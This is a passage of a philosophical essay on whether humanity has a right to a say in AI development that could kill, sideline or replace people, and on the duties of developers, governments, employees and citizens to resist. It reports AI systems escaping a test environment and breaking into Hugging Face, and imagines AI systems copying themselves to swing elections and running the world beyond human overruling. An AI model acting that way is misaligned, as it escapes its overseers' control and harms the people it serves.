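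The second step is clearest for the killing and sidelining cases. Some researchers doubt that the danger is real. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil would like more attention to how companies and governments use AI now. Disagreement about the danger gives people more reason to want a say, although nobody would need one if the danger were imaginary. In the same way, a patient has more reason to want her doctors to ask her about an operation when they disagree about how dangerous it is.

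Citizens of democracies can vote for legislators who regulate AI companies, but a farmer in Kenya cannot vote in American elections. Even Americans have little influence, according to Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on AI researchers in San Francisco. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that when twentieth-century factories brought in machines, most of their workers had unions that could bargain over pay and safety. Most office workers today have nobody to bargain for them. Sun also described a man at an AI workshop who was less worried about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. She does not think his view is common inside AI companies.

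The first step is a general moral claim, and it needs the most defence. Philosophers have offered at least four grounds for it, and they do not all support the same kind of say.

### The all-affected principle

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) states the modern principle that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces this idea to a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all," which originally concerned guardians who shared responsibility for the same child.

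The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, arrives at the all-affected principle by asking who should belong to an electorate. People cannot settle this by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Countries usually rely on shared territory or history. Goodin thinks this makes sense only because neighbours tend to affect each other's interests, so it would be better to start from those interests. He also thinks that giving a vote only to people bound by a law leaves too many out. For example, a fishing quota that binds a country's own fishermen also affects foreign ones. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the rule that everyone subject to the law should vote needs the all-affected principle as a supplement.

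The principle is hard to apply because who is affected can depend on what is decided. If a parliament votes to build a dam that would flood a valley across the border, the people of the valley lose their homes and should have had a vote. If it votes against the dam, nothing happens to them, and they apparently had no right to vote. Nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Since almost anything could be on the agenda, he concludes that virtually everyone everywhere should ideally vote on virtually everything. He recognises that this is impossible and suggests that international law could instead require compensation for people whose interests a decision affects.

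*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. This objection matters much less for AI that could replace humanity, because a decision that might kill everyone clearly affects everyone, so no one needs the principle to draw a boundary.

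Even a narrower principle would include foreigners. In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) would give a vote to everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. A government that could forbid a company to train a dangerous system has both, and the consequences seem foreseeable when the company itself has warned of them. Goodin's alternative of compensation would fail if AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

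### The right not to bear a risk without consent

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and she never finds out. He has not injured her, but most people would say he has wronged her, because he had no right to gamble with her life. If so, an AI company could also wrong people by taking a serious risk with their lives, even if everyone survived.

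A right against all such risks would forbid driving, since every driver puts pedestrians in some danger. To avoid this, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that each person has a right not to have others expose her to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. In return for the danger they face from cars, pedestrians can drive, call an ambulance and buy food that arrived by lorry.

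AI development does not yet look like a fair system of risk-taking that works to everyone's advantage. A herder in Mongolia would face the same risk of death as a company's shareholders but might get very little of the profit. A treaty that guaranteed everyone a share of the benefits would make the system fairer. It might still not work to his advantage, because cheaper medicine may not be worth a one-in-ten chance that his whole family dies. The shareholders have no authority to accept that risk for him, even if they may be happy to accept it for themselves.

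### Collective self-determination

In *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), the political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in jointly authoring the institutions that govern them, as well as an interest in basic justice. A foreign power that ran a country fairly and efficiently against its people's will would still violate the first interest.

A right to a say could explain, without relying on loyalty to our species, what is wrong with the offer Bernard Williams's aliens make to run our societies better than we do. It also explains what the retired bus driver has lost, even if the AI-run courts reach fairer verdicts than the old ones did.

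A defender of the AI systems could answer that they might be fellow citizens rather than a foreign power. In *Moral Status and Political Membership*, Mathias Risse (2023) considers whether they could be. He distinguishes a slow and relatively harmonious integration of AI into human life from a fast and radical one. If it is slow, people will have time to consider whether machines have moral status and whether that status should bring political rights. Risse asks whether taking part in politics requires some mental capacity beyond intelligence and self-consciousness, and finds it useful to compare AI systems with animals. A dog, for instance, has interests that the law should protect, but it cannot defend a policy to people who disagree.

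If the change is fast, people may no longer decide who belongs. Risse then considers what moral status superintelligent machines might recognise in us. He outlines a possible political order based on public reason, in which humans and machines would justify their shared rules to each other in terms both could accept. Humans would keep some self-determination, but only if the machines were willing. People who want to be sure of a say would therefore need to secure it before such machines exist.

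### Freedom from domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. The slave still lives at the master's mercy. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will. People can live under a power without being dominated if they can control and challenge it, as citizens do through courts and elections.

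On this view, people have a complaint long before an AI system harms anyone. If a few executives could each decide to release a system that would end human control of the world, everyone else would already depend on their goodwill, however conscientious they were. The sidelining case is even closer to Pettit's example, because the bus driver lives comfortably under systems that nobody can overrule.

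Pettit thinks only agents can dominate people, which rules out floods and droughts. If the AI systems in the sidelining case were complicated machinery with no purposes of their own, and everyone who built them had died, the bus driver might be trapped without anyone dominating her. Stilz's argument would still apply, because the bus driver would not be governing herself. Freedom from domination does not require a vote on every new AI model. A regulator with real power over the companies might be enough if voters could dismiss the people who appointed it.

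### The Trinity test and messages to the stars

The argument should also give sensible answers about other technologies. On 16 July 1945, scientists working for the United States Army exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico, in a test called Trinity. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible, and later calculations supported him. Because the project was secret, nobody consulted the rest of the world.

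It would be odd to say that the scientists wronged all of humanity if they had excellent reasons to think the atmosphere was safe. The first step of the argument concerns grave risks, and a right to vote on every imagined danger would stop most experiments. The way they settled the question is more troubling, because the people who wanted the bomb also decided how small a chance of disaster was small enough. According to the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her that they would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been greater than about three in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

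Families on nearby ranches had a much stronger complaint. The army did not warn or evacuate them before the test, and radioactive dust fell on their gardens and on the roofs from which they collected drinking water. They faced a serious risk without any say in it, and the argument correctly implies that the test wronged them.

AI differs from the ignition problem because its builders do not claim to have ruled out a catastrophe. Sun points out that the leaders of AI companies speak openly about the risk and keep building AI anyway.

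Messages to extraterrestrials are a harder test, because nobody can calculate the risk. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send one towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. In 2015 a group of scientists and entrepreneurs that included Elon Musk called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. In 2017 the organisation METI International helped send another to a star about 12 light years away, close enough for a reply to arrive within a generation. The senders cannot call a message back, and if a hostile civilisation received it, people not yet born might be harmed.

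Some supporters answer that any aliens able to harm us could already detect our radar, so a deliberate message adds hardly any risk. If they are right, the senders need nobody's permission, but if they are wrong, a few enthusiasts have risked everyone's future. Most of us would want someone other than the enthusiasts to judge whether they are right. So people need a say in whether to accept a known risk, and also in who assesses the risk and what level is acceptable, especially when nobody can put a number on it.

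### Earlier technologies and the problem of vetoes

Nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the internet, so why should AI be different? One answer is that these technologies spread gradually, and governments could regulate them once the dangers were clear. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but voters can demand lower speed limits. They would have no such recourse after an AI system had taken control that no human could take back.

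People have also voted on technologies that frightened them. In 1978 Austrians decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. The voters may have misjudged the danger, but few people think the government was wrong to ask them.

A more difficult objection is that a right to a say might give every person a veto. If building advanced AI required everyone's consent, one person could block a project that everyone else wanted. That person could use the same veto to block a vaccine programme that put them at a tiny risk.

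The all-affected principle does not require unanimity, since a voter has a say even when she loses. It may not require equal votes either. Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. In the killing case everyone could lose their life, so the votes would be roughly equal, although a five-year-old has more years to lose than a man of ninety. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure would have a lot at stake on the other side.

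Hansson's right is more demanding, because other people's votes do not count as my consent. But his exception for fair systems prevents the worst results, so the man in Portugal cannot veto a vaccine programme that protects him and spreads its risks fairly. He would have a valid objection to a gamble with his life that mainly benefited others, even if most people had voted for it.

### A humanity without institutions

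Each people can object on its own behalf to AI systems running the world, even if humanity as a whole is not the kind of group that can have a right to self-determination. Stilz has in mind groups whose members already govern themselves together, and humanity has no parliament, courts or history of governing itself. But Danes, Ghanaians and Brazilians already have this right, and AI systems that ran the world would take it away from all of them.

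A decision can also be too large for any one country. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö quotes three tests that David Held, a theorist of global democracy, proposed for deciding at what level to handle a problem: how many peoples it affects, how severely, and whether governments at a lower level could deal with it adequately. AI that could replace humanity would affect every people as severely as anything can, and no country can protect itself by banning such systems only at home.

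Countries have agreed on global rules before. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But a treaty gives people only an indirect say, and a dictator's signature is weak evidence of what his subjects think. Choosing people by lottery to deliberate could partly correct for this. In 2021, a Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen this way from around the world to discuss climate change. It had no power to bind anyone, but it showed that people without a common language or government can deliberate together.

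Suppose that no procedure could give everyone a fair say for another thirty years. One could argue that nobody can have a duty to hold an impossible vote, but the companies do not have to build the system in the meantime. A surgeon who needs an interpreter to obtain consent should wait for one unless the patient will die first. A government might reply that a rival will build the system anyway, so waiting would not preserve the choice. That would be a reason for the two governments to negotiate, but it would not show that people have lost their claim to a say.

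### Voters who do not exist yet

Future people cannot vote on whether AI should replace humanity, although the decision would affect them more than anyone. Their interests still matter, just as parents may not recklessly risk their children's lives even though children cannot vote either. Wales has a commissioner who speaks for future generations, and other countries could appoint similar trustees to argue against decisions that their descendants would have reason to resent.

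The trustees would have stronger grounds to object on behalf of future people if AI systems sidelined humanity than if they killed everyone. Later generations would still exist if humanity were sidelined. If everyone were killed, those generations would never exist, and on Finneron-Burns's view nobody can wrong people who never exist.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems. Systems that haven't been built have no interests, so leaving them out of a vote on whether to build them wrongs no one. Once they exist and have moral status, a decision to switch them off affects their interests. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (2019) discusses what humans and superintelligent machines would owe each other, which might include a share in political decisions. Giving each system one vote would be dangerous, because a system that could make a million copies of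 itself overnight could use their votes to win elections. Humans would need to agree on rules about copying before granting votes, or protect AI systems in some other way.

### Whether a majority could choose to die out

In the dying-out case, nobody makes a collective decision. Suppose instead that 80% of voters in a world referendum agree that humanity should make way for AI successors, and the law then forbids everyone to have children.

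A vote open to every adult can still produce an unjust result, such as a town's decision to seize one family's house. Whether to have a child is among the most personal choices anyone makes, and an 80% majority has no authority to make it for the other 20%.

The majority could still greatly harm the minority without forbidding anything. As they died out, they might leave their land, the power stations and the courts to the AI successors. Parents in the minority would be free to raise children, but those children would grow up in something very like the sidelining case. A majority could therefore validly choose the dying-out case for itself only if it left the minority enough land and working institutions to keep governing itself.

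A majority could not choose for the minority's descendants. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living," meaning that each generation may use it but must not ruin it for the next. Elections are fair to the losers partly because they or their children can win a later one. A vote to hand the world to systems that no human could ever switch off would deprive later generations of that chance.

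### What people have demanded

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the companies did not pause. In its open letter, which Bareis and colleagues quote, the institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and said that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders."

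The complaint about unelected leaders suggests that elected leaders could make the decision. Pettit would be satisfied if voters could hold those leaders to account, but the American president answers only to Americans. A Kenyan would have no more influence over him than over the head of an AI company.

The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. The ban was to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people could develop superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

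Because the Statement requires both conditions, developers would need the public's agreement even to build a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. This is close to the conclusion that building such AI without giving people a say wrongs them even if it turns out well. But the Statement does not specify how much support counts as strong or which public would have to give it. Sixty per cent of Americans might support building superintelligence, for example, while most Indians opposed it.

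Catholic social teaching adds that people ought to use their say. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the Pope signed his letter on AI on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers' right to form associations. The Church's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine* (2004) derives participation from subsidiarity and calls it a duty for everyone. If that is right, the bus driver should have spoken up while her vote could still change something. Such a duty assumes that people have some way to take part, which Sun thinks most of them lack.

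### What polls show

Most of the available polls come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. They consistently show unease about the pace of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

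Three surveys asked about systems more like those that could replace people: Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*; Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published; and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Whether to pause AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% against |
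| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How companies should develop AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks | 64% said never or only once it is safe and controllable; 16% said through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |

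The wording of the questions probably raised some of these figures. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a pause and gave no argument against one. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and survey respondents tend to agree. When the institute made voters choose between two policies, they preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. Many of them apparently wanted some control over AI and would take a ban if nothing milder was available.

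In Bryson Gillette's survey, 66% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and almost as many, 65%, said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. But 23% called potential extinction a bad reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others may have misread a confusing question.

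The polls also differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned, which would matter if the votes of people with more years to lose counted for more. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 41% of those under 35.

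Americans are less sure who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most common choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, followed by AI companies. People who would leave the decision to scientists keep their right to a say as long as they can take the decision back, just as a patient does when she asks a doctor to choose a treatment.

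These results are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to let AI replace them, but poor evidence of what people would decide after a serious debate, since respondents gave quick answers without hearing each other's arguments. Nobody is obliged to act on a poll, either. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected self-driving lorries to take his job, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

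### Whether people may refuse

If a council lets residents choose the colour of a motorway bridge but will build the bridge whatever they think, the residents have no say in whether it is built. Similarly, people who could influence only the terms on which AI replaces humanity would have no say in whether it does. A right to a say in whether humanity is replaced must therefore allow people to answer no.

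A right to a say need not let each person stop the whole project. Under the all-affected principle, someone can vote no and lose. Under Hansson's right, she can still object unless the risk is part of a fair system that benefits her. On Stilz's view, a people can refuse to live under AI rule, and other countries ought to respect that refusal even if they would welcome AI rule themselves. In the merging case, people can refuse for themselves alone. The woman who had an implant after her stroke can decline further changes without stopping her granddaughter from having them.

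Pettit's argument also implies that one opportunity to say no is not enough, because people are free from domination only if they can go on challenging those in power. A population that voted unanimously for permanent AI rule would be using its freedom to give it up. John Stuart Mill made a similar point about a man who sells himself into slavery. We normally let people decide for themselves because we value their liberty, and that reason cannot support a decision to give up all liberty. On this view, people may delegate as much as they like to AI systems, provided they can take back the powers they delegate.

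Refusing is also easier to reverse than handing over control for good. Refusing can still do irreversible harm to some people, such as a patient who dies of a disease that AI would have cured.

People are not obliged to use a right to refuse, so the right alone cannot show that they must reject AI successors. It does give the builders a duty not to go ahead without asking, and it gives people a reason to resist even if they don't think replacement would be bad. Someone who hopes a candidate will win the next election should still object if the army installs her before the vote. Similarly, a successionist who would vote for AI successors has reason to oppose a company that creates them without asking anyone.

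## Who would have to resist, and by what means

Even if replacement would wrong everyone alive, a particular person might not have a duty to resist it. A dentist in Norway, for example, builds no AI systems and cannot stop anyone else from building them. A duty on humanity to prevent replacement would not settle whether she should write to her member of parliament, give up her practice or continue working as before.

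### Duties of a group that cannot act

The philosopher Virginia Held raised this problem in a 1970 paper on whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In one of her examples, strangers in an underground carriage watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop the attacker, but nobody acts. Held thought we could blame the strangers as a group if any reasonable person would have seen what they had to do. If that was unclear, she thought we might still blame them for not organising themselves to decide what to do.

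Schmid similarly argues in *Collective Responsibilities* that strangers can deserve blame together if they have the right kind of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The passengers have this knowledge because the attack is happening in front of them. But people who worry about AI disagree about how likely replacement is and whether a treaty, a pause or better safety research would prevent it.

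Collins argues in *Group duties* that only collectives can have duties of their own, which excludes random collections of people. A collective, such as a company or a state, has procedures for making decisions. She calls people who share a goal but have no way of deciding together, like unconnected campaigners for the same cause, a coalition, and people with neither a combination. In *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, she argues that only moral agents can have a duty to act, and that a group without enough structure is not an agent.

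Humanity is a combination, so on this view it has no duty to resist replacement. Only individual people and organised bodies do. Collins thinks that people who could prevent a serious harm by forming a body that can act may have a duty to help form it, even if each of them, like the dentist, can achieve very little alone. If a swimmer is drowning so far out that only a human chain could reach him, no one on the beach can rescue him alone, but each person can call for a chain or take the nearest hand.

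In *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, Kahn extends these "collectivization duties" to people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice in the future, and argues that they should act now as a precaution. The argument applies well to AI because replacement has not happened, but we already know who many of the contributors would be.

Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, finds Collins's categories too rigid. She recalls a ride when her friend Jane had a bad fall and the two other riders stopped to help. Schwenkenbecher would start from what people know about what they could do together, and worry less about what type of group they form. The two views lead to similar advice for the dentist, who should find out whether others are willing to act and let them know that she is.

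### Developers, governments, employees and citizens

The companies that build advanced AI have the strictest duty, because they would be doing the wrong themselves. Their boards and chief executives can stop a project, and each company can stop endangering people without the others' cooperation, just as a factory can stop poisoning a river without waiting for the factory upstream. The duty covers only work that could plausibly lead to replacement, which excludes products such as software for reading X-rays.

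Some developers believe they protect people by staying in the race to build AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues understood the danger but thought no one else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his posts.

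In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, says that the company was at first unsure whether to do research that makes AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. He describes how employees who believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good can defend compromises on safety as altruism.

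One former employee, Coxon, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he feared that the pressure to race would lead to it. But even if Anthropic has behaved well so far, a company could use the argument for staying ahead to excuse almost any risk, as long as it could point to a rival that would take a bigger one.

Governments have the next strongest duty, because people rely on them for protection against what others might do. In *The Transfer of Duties*, Collins and Lawford-Smith explain many of a state's duties as ones that individuals have passed on to it. The dentist cannot inspect a data centre or fine its owner, but her taxes help fund a state that can.

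In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). If he is right, that is a reason to negotiate a joint pause. The American and Chinese governments are like the people on the beach, and each could take a first step, for example by offering to open its data centres to inspectors if the other does the same. Krueger (2026), the AI researcher who co-wrote *ARCHES*, wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI because he thinks nothing else would reduce the risk of extinction to an acceptable level.

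Employees contribute to their company's actions but don't decide them. A researcher who trains the most capable models contributes far more than a cook in the canteen. Collins holds that members of a collective should use their roles to help the collective do its duty. The researcher can object to a dangerous training run, but the cook's role gives him hardly any influence over it.

Citizens usually have the weakest duty, which they fulfil mostly through their governments. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that citizens of powerful and wealthy states should try to make those states fulfil their duties better. An American voter therefore has a stronger duty than a Kenyan farmer, whose government has little influence over AI companies. Collins adds that when people could do more good together than separately, they should signal that they are willing to coordinate.

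After Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told the public what to do. Collins's modest answer would be to vote for people who will make the government act, and to let others know that you would support them. More than 50,000 people had signed the Statement on Superintelligence when the Center for AI Safety reported on it.

### Delmas on the duty to resist injustice

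Many philosophers think that people in reasonably just states have a duty to obey the law. Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist*, argues that the usual grounds for this duty also oblige people to resist injustice, sometimes by breaking the law. According to a review published by LSE (2019), one of her starting points is the Freedom Riders, Black and white activists who rode buses together through the American South in 1961 to challenge segregation. Delmas thinks they were doing their duty, though many people admire them for going beyond it.

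She was writing about oppression that already exists, so her four grounds do not all apply equally well to replacement. The first is the natural duty of justice, which John Rawls described as a duty to support just institutions and help establish them where they are missing, at least when this requires little sacrifice. This duty applies well to the killing and sidelining cases, in which a few companies, or the systems they built, would impose a future on everyone else. It also gives citizens a reason to campaign for a regulator or a treaty. In the dying-out case, nobody suffers an injustice if people really choose freely.

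Delmas also appeals to fairness. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens, and she infers that they should not go along with schemes that exploit people. An engineer whose stock rises in value while her company risks strangers' lives benefits from such a scheme. A pensioner who uses a chatbot to write to her landlord benefits so little that she can hardly owe much on this argument, and the herder in Mongolia may not benefit at all.

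The Samaritan duty requires people to rescue others from grave danger when they can do so without great risk or sacrifice. The danger is grave in the killing case, but a citizen who worries about AI may not know what would help, unlike someone who sees a child drowning in a pond. The duty is much clearer for an engineer who discovers that her company has concealed a dangerous test result. The retired bus driver in the sidelining case is comfortable, so she needs no rescue unless AI systems start to outbid people for food and energy.

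Delmas's last ground is membership of a political community, whose members owe it to each other to defend their dignity. This ground best explains why the bus driver's neighbours should stand up for her, since she has lost her standing as a citizen but not her comfort. It gives people less reason to defend foreigners, although an American company may endanger Kenyans as much as Americans. A review on the blog Crooked Timber (2018) raises the question of whether Delmas should have counted five grounds instead of four. If dignity were a separate ground, it could justify defending people everywhere.

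In the merging case, none of these grounds gives people a duty to interfere as long as those who refuse to change keep their rights.

In a Rutgers review of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist*, the reviewer doubts that the traditional arguments for obeying the law imply duties to resist. The reviewer would find it surprising, for example, if Rawls's duty of justice sometimes required people to riot. This objection is a serious problem for deriving citizens' duties from Delmas's account. It matters less for developers and their employees, because their duty not to endanger others doesn't depend on why people should obey the law.

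### How much one person must give up

In 1972 Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Hardly anything is comparable to the deaths of eight billion people. A night cleaner in Manchester who earns just enough to pay her rent might therefore have to spend every free hour campaigning, if each hour helped a little.

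The philosopher Liam Murphy proposed that nobody has to sacrifice more than she would if everyone else did their share. If all adults in rich countries did theirs, the cleaner might only have to vote and sign a petition. But if two children are drowning in a shallow pond and the only other adult walks away, you cannot stop after saving one. People sometimes have to make up for what others fail to do, at least when it is easy.

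What can fairly be asked of someone has to depend on how much resisting would harm her life, as well as on how much she contributes to the danger. A cleaner at an AI company could lose her home if she resigned, and her work has almost no connection with the models, so it isn't wrong for her to keep the job. A senior researcher with ample savings has much less excuse for training a system that she believes could kill everyone.

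Many employees could do something to resist, but would take a serious risk by refusing dangerous work outright. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her job might have to leave the country if she lost it, but she could at least ask to move to a less dangerous project. People with more money could pay the legal and living costs of those who refuse, so that refusing would not require great personal sacrifice.

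### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI systems had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development. They were particularly worried that AI systems would design their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control them.

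They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted to make one possible in case it became necessary.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day. Of the 1,134 people on it, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but also a recruiter and an account executive. The list names 867 people. The other 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared for their jobs or disliked publicity.

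Several signatories described the problem much as Collins would. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in America, China and the companies saw that all the others wanted to slow down too. Stephanie Chan, also at Google, named antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle. A government could remove that obstacle. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

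Signing was therefore a step towards forming a group that could act, but it did not determine what each signatory had a duty to do. A recruiter may have few other ways to influence AI policy. Amodei can change what Anthropic builds, so he cannot fulfil a developer's duty by asking the government for help.

OpenAI supported the statement as a company. It said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to work led by the US government, according to the response reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. But it also reports Sam Altman's remark that the Hugging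 Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Companies can evidently stop for a time without a treaty if they think the danger is serious enough.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI later called for a coordinated slowdown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, but President Trump dismissed the idea.

### Whether to resign or stay

Coxon had signed the statement in July. Six weeks later he resigned, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were gambling with people's lives. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and Axios reports that he left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but nobody could easily accuse him of exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology to make his shares more valuable.

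He asked researchers at other companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. In Fortune (2026), Hubinger puts a more than 10% chance on AI killing everyone within the next decade and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thinks the risk from present models is low, and he has not resigned.

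Both men could be doing their duty. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities, so by leaving he stopped helping to make AI more powerful. Hubinger works on making models safer, and without people like him the company might build the same systems with less scrutiny. His reason for staying would weaken if managers ignored his warnings and used his reputation to reassure regulators, or if he could no longer speak publicly about the danger.

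Alex Turner tried to change Google DeepMind's policy before he left the company. He rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative proposal. He announced his resignation in July because Google had signed a Pentagon contract that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight.

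Turner's complaint shows that resigning from an AI company is not always a protest against replacement. Tech Brew (2026) describes two resignations in February that happened for other reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because of advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic over "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and he planned to study poetry. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he only wanted to say goodbye honestly before a period of quiet.

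Someone who leaves quietly stops contributing to the danger but does little to help others organise against it. Whether she owes them more depends on what she has already done and what she can still do without undue hardship. Speaking out can have a large effect. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards, heightened by the chief executives' own calls for a slowdown.

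### From speech to civil disobedience

Philosophers who write about self-defence and war usually set conditions on harming someone to prevent a wrong. The harm must be necessary, meaning no gentler method would work. It must be proportionate to the good it is likely to do and have a reasonable chance of success. The person harmed must also be liable, meaning she has lost her usual protection against harm because she is responsible for the threat.

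Speaking and voting easily meet these conditions because they violate nobody's rights. So does refusing to work on a dangerous system. An engineer who resigns may cost her employer a lot of money, but the employer does not own her labour. If hospitals rely on software she maintains, she should hand it over properly before she leaves. Lawful marches and pickets may annoy people, but people in a free country have to put up with some noise.

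Civil disobedience needs more justification. Rawls defines it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. Protesters might sit in the entrance of an AI company's office and wait for the police to arrest them. Unlike the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation itself, these protesters would be breaking a trespass law that they probably think is reasonable. They need a good reason to break it, and Rawls would ask whether they had tried normal political channels first.

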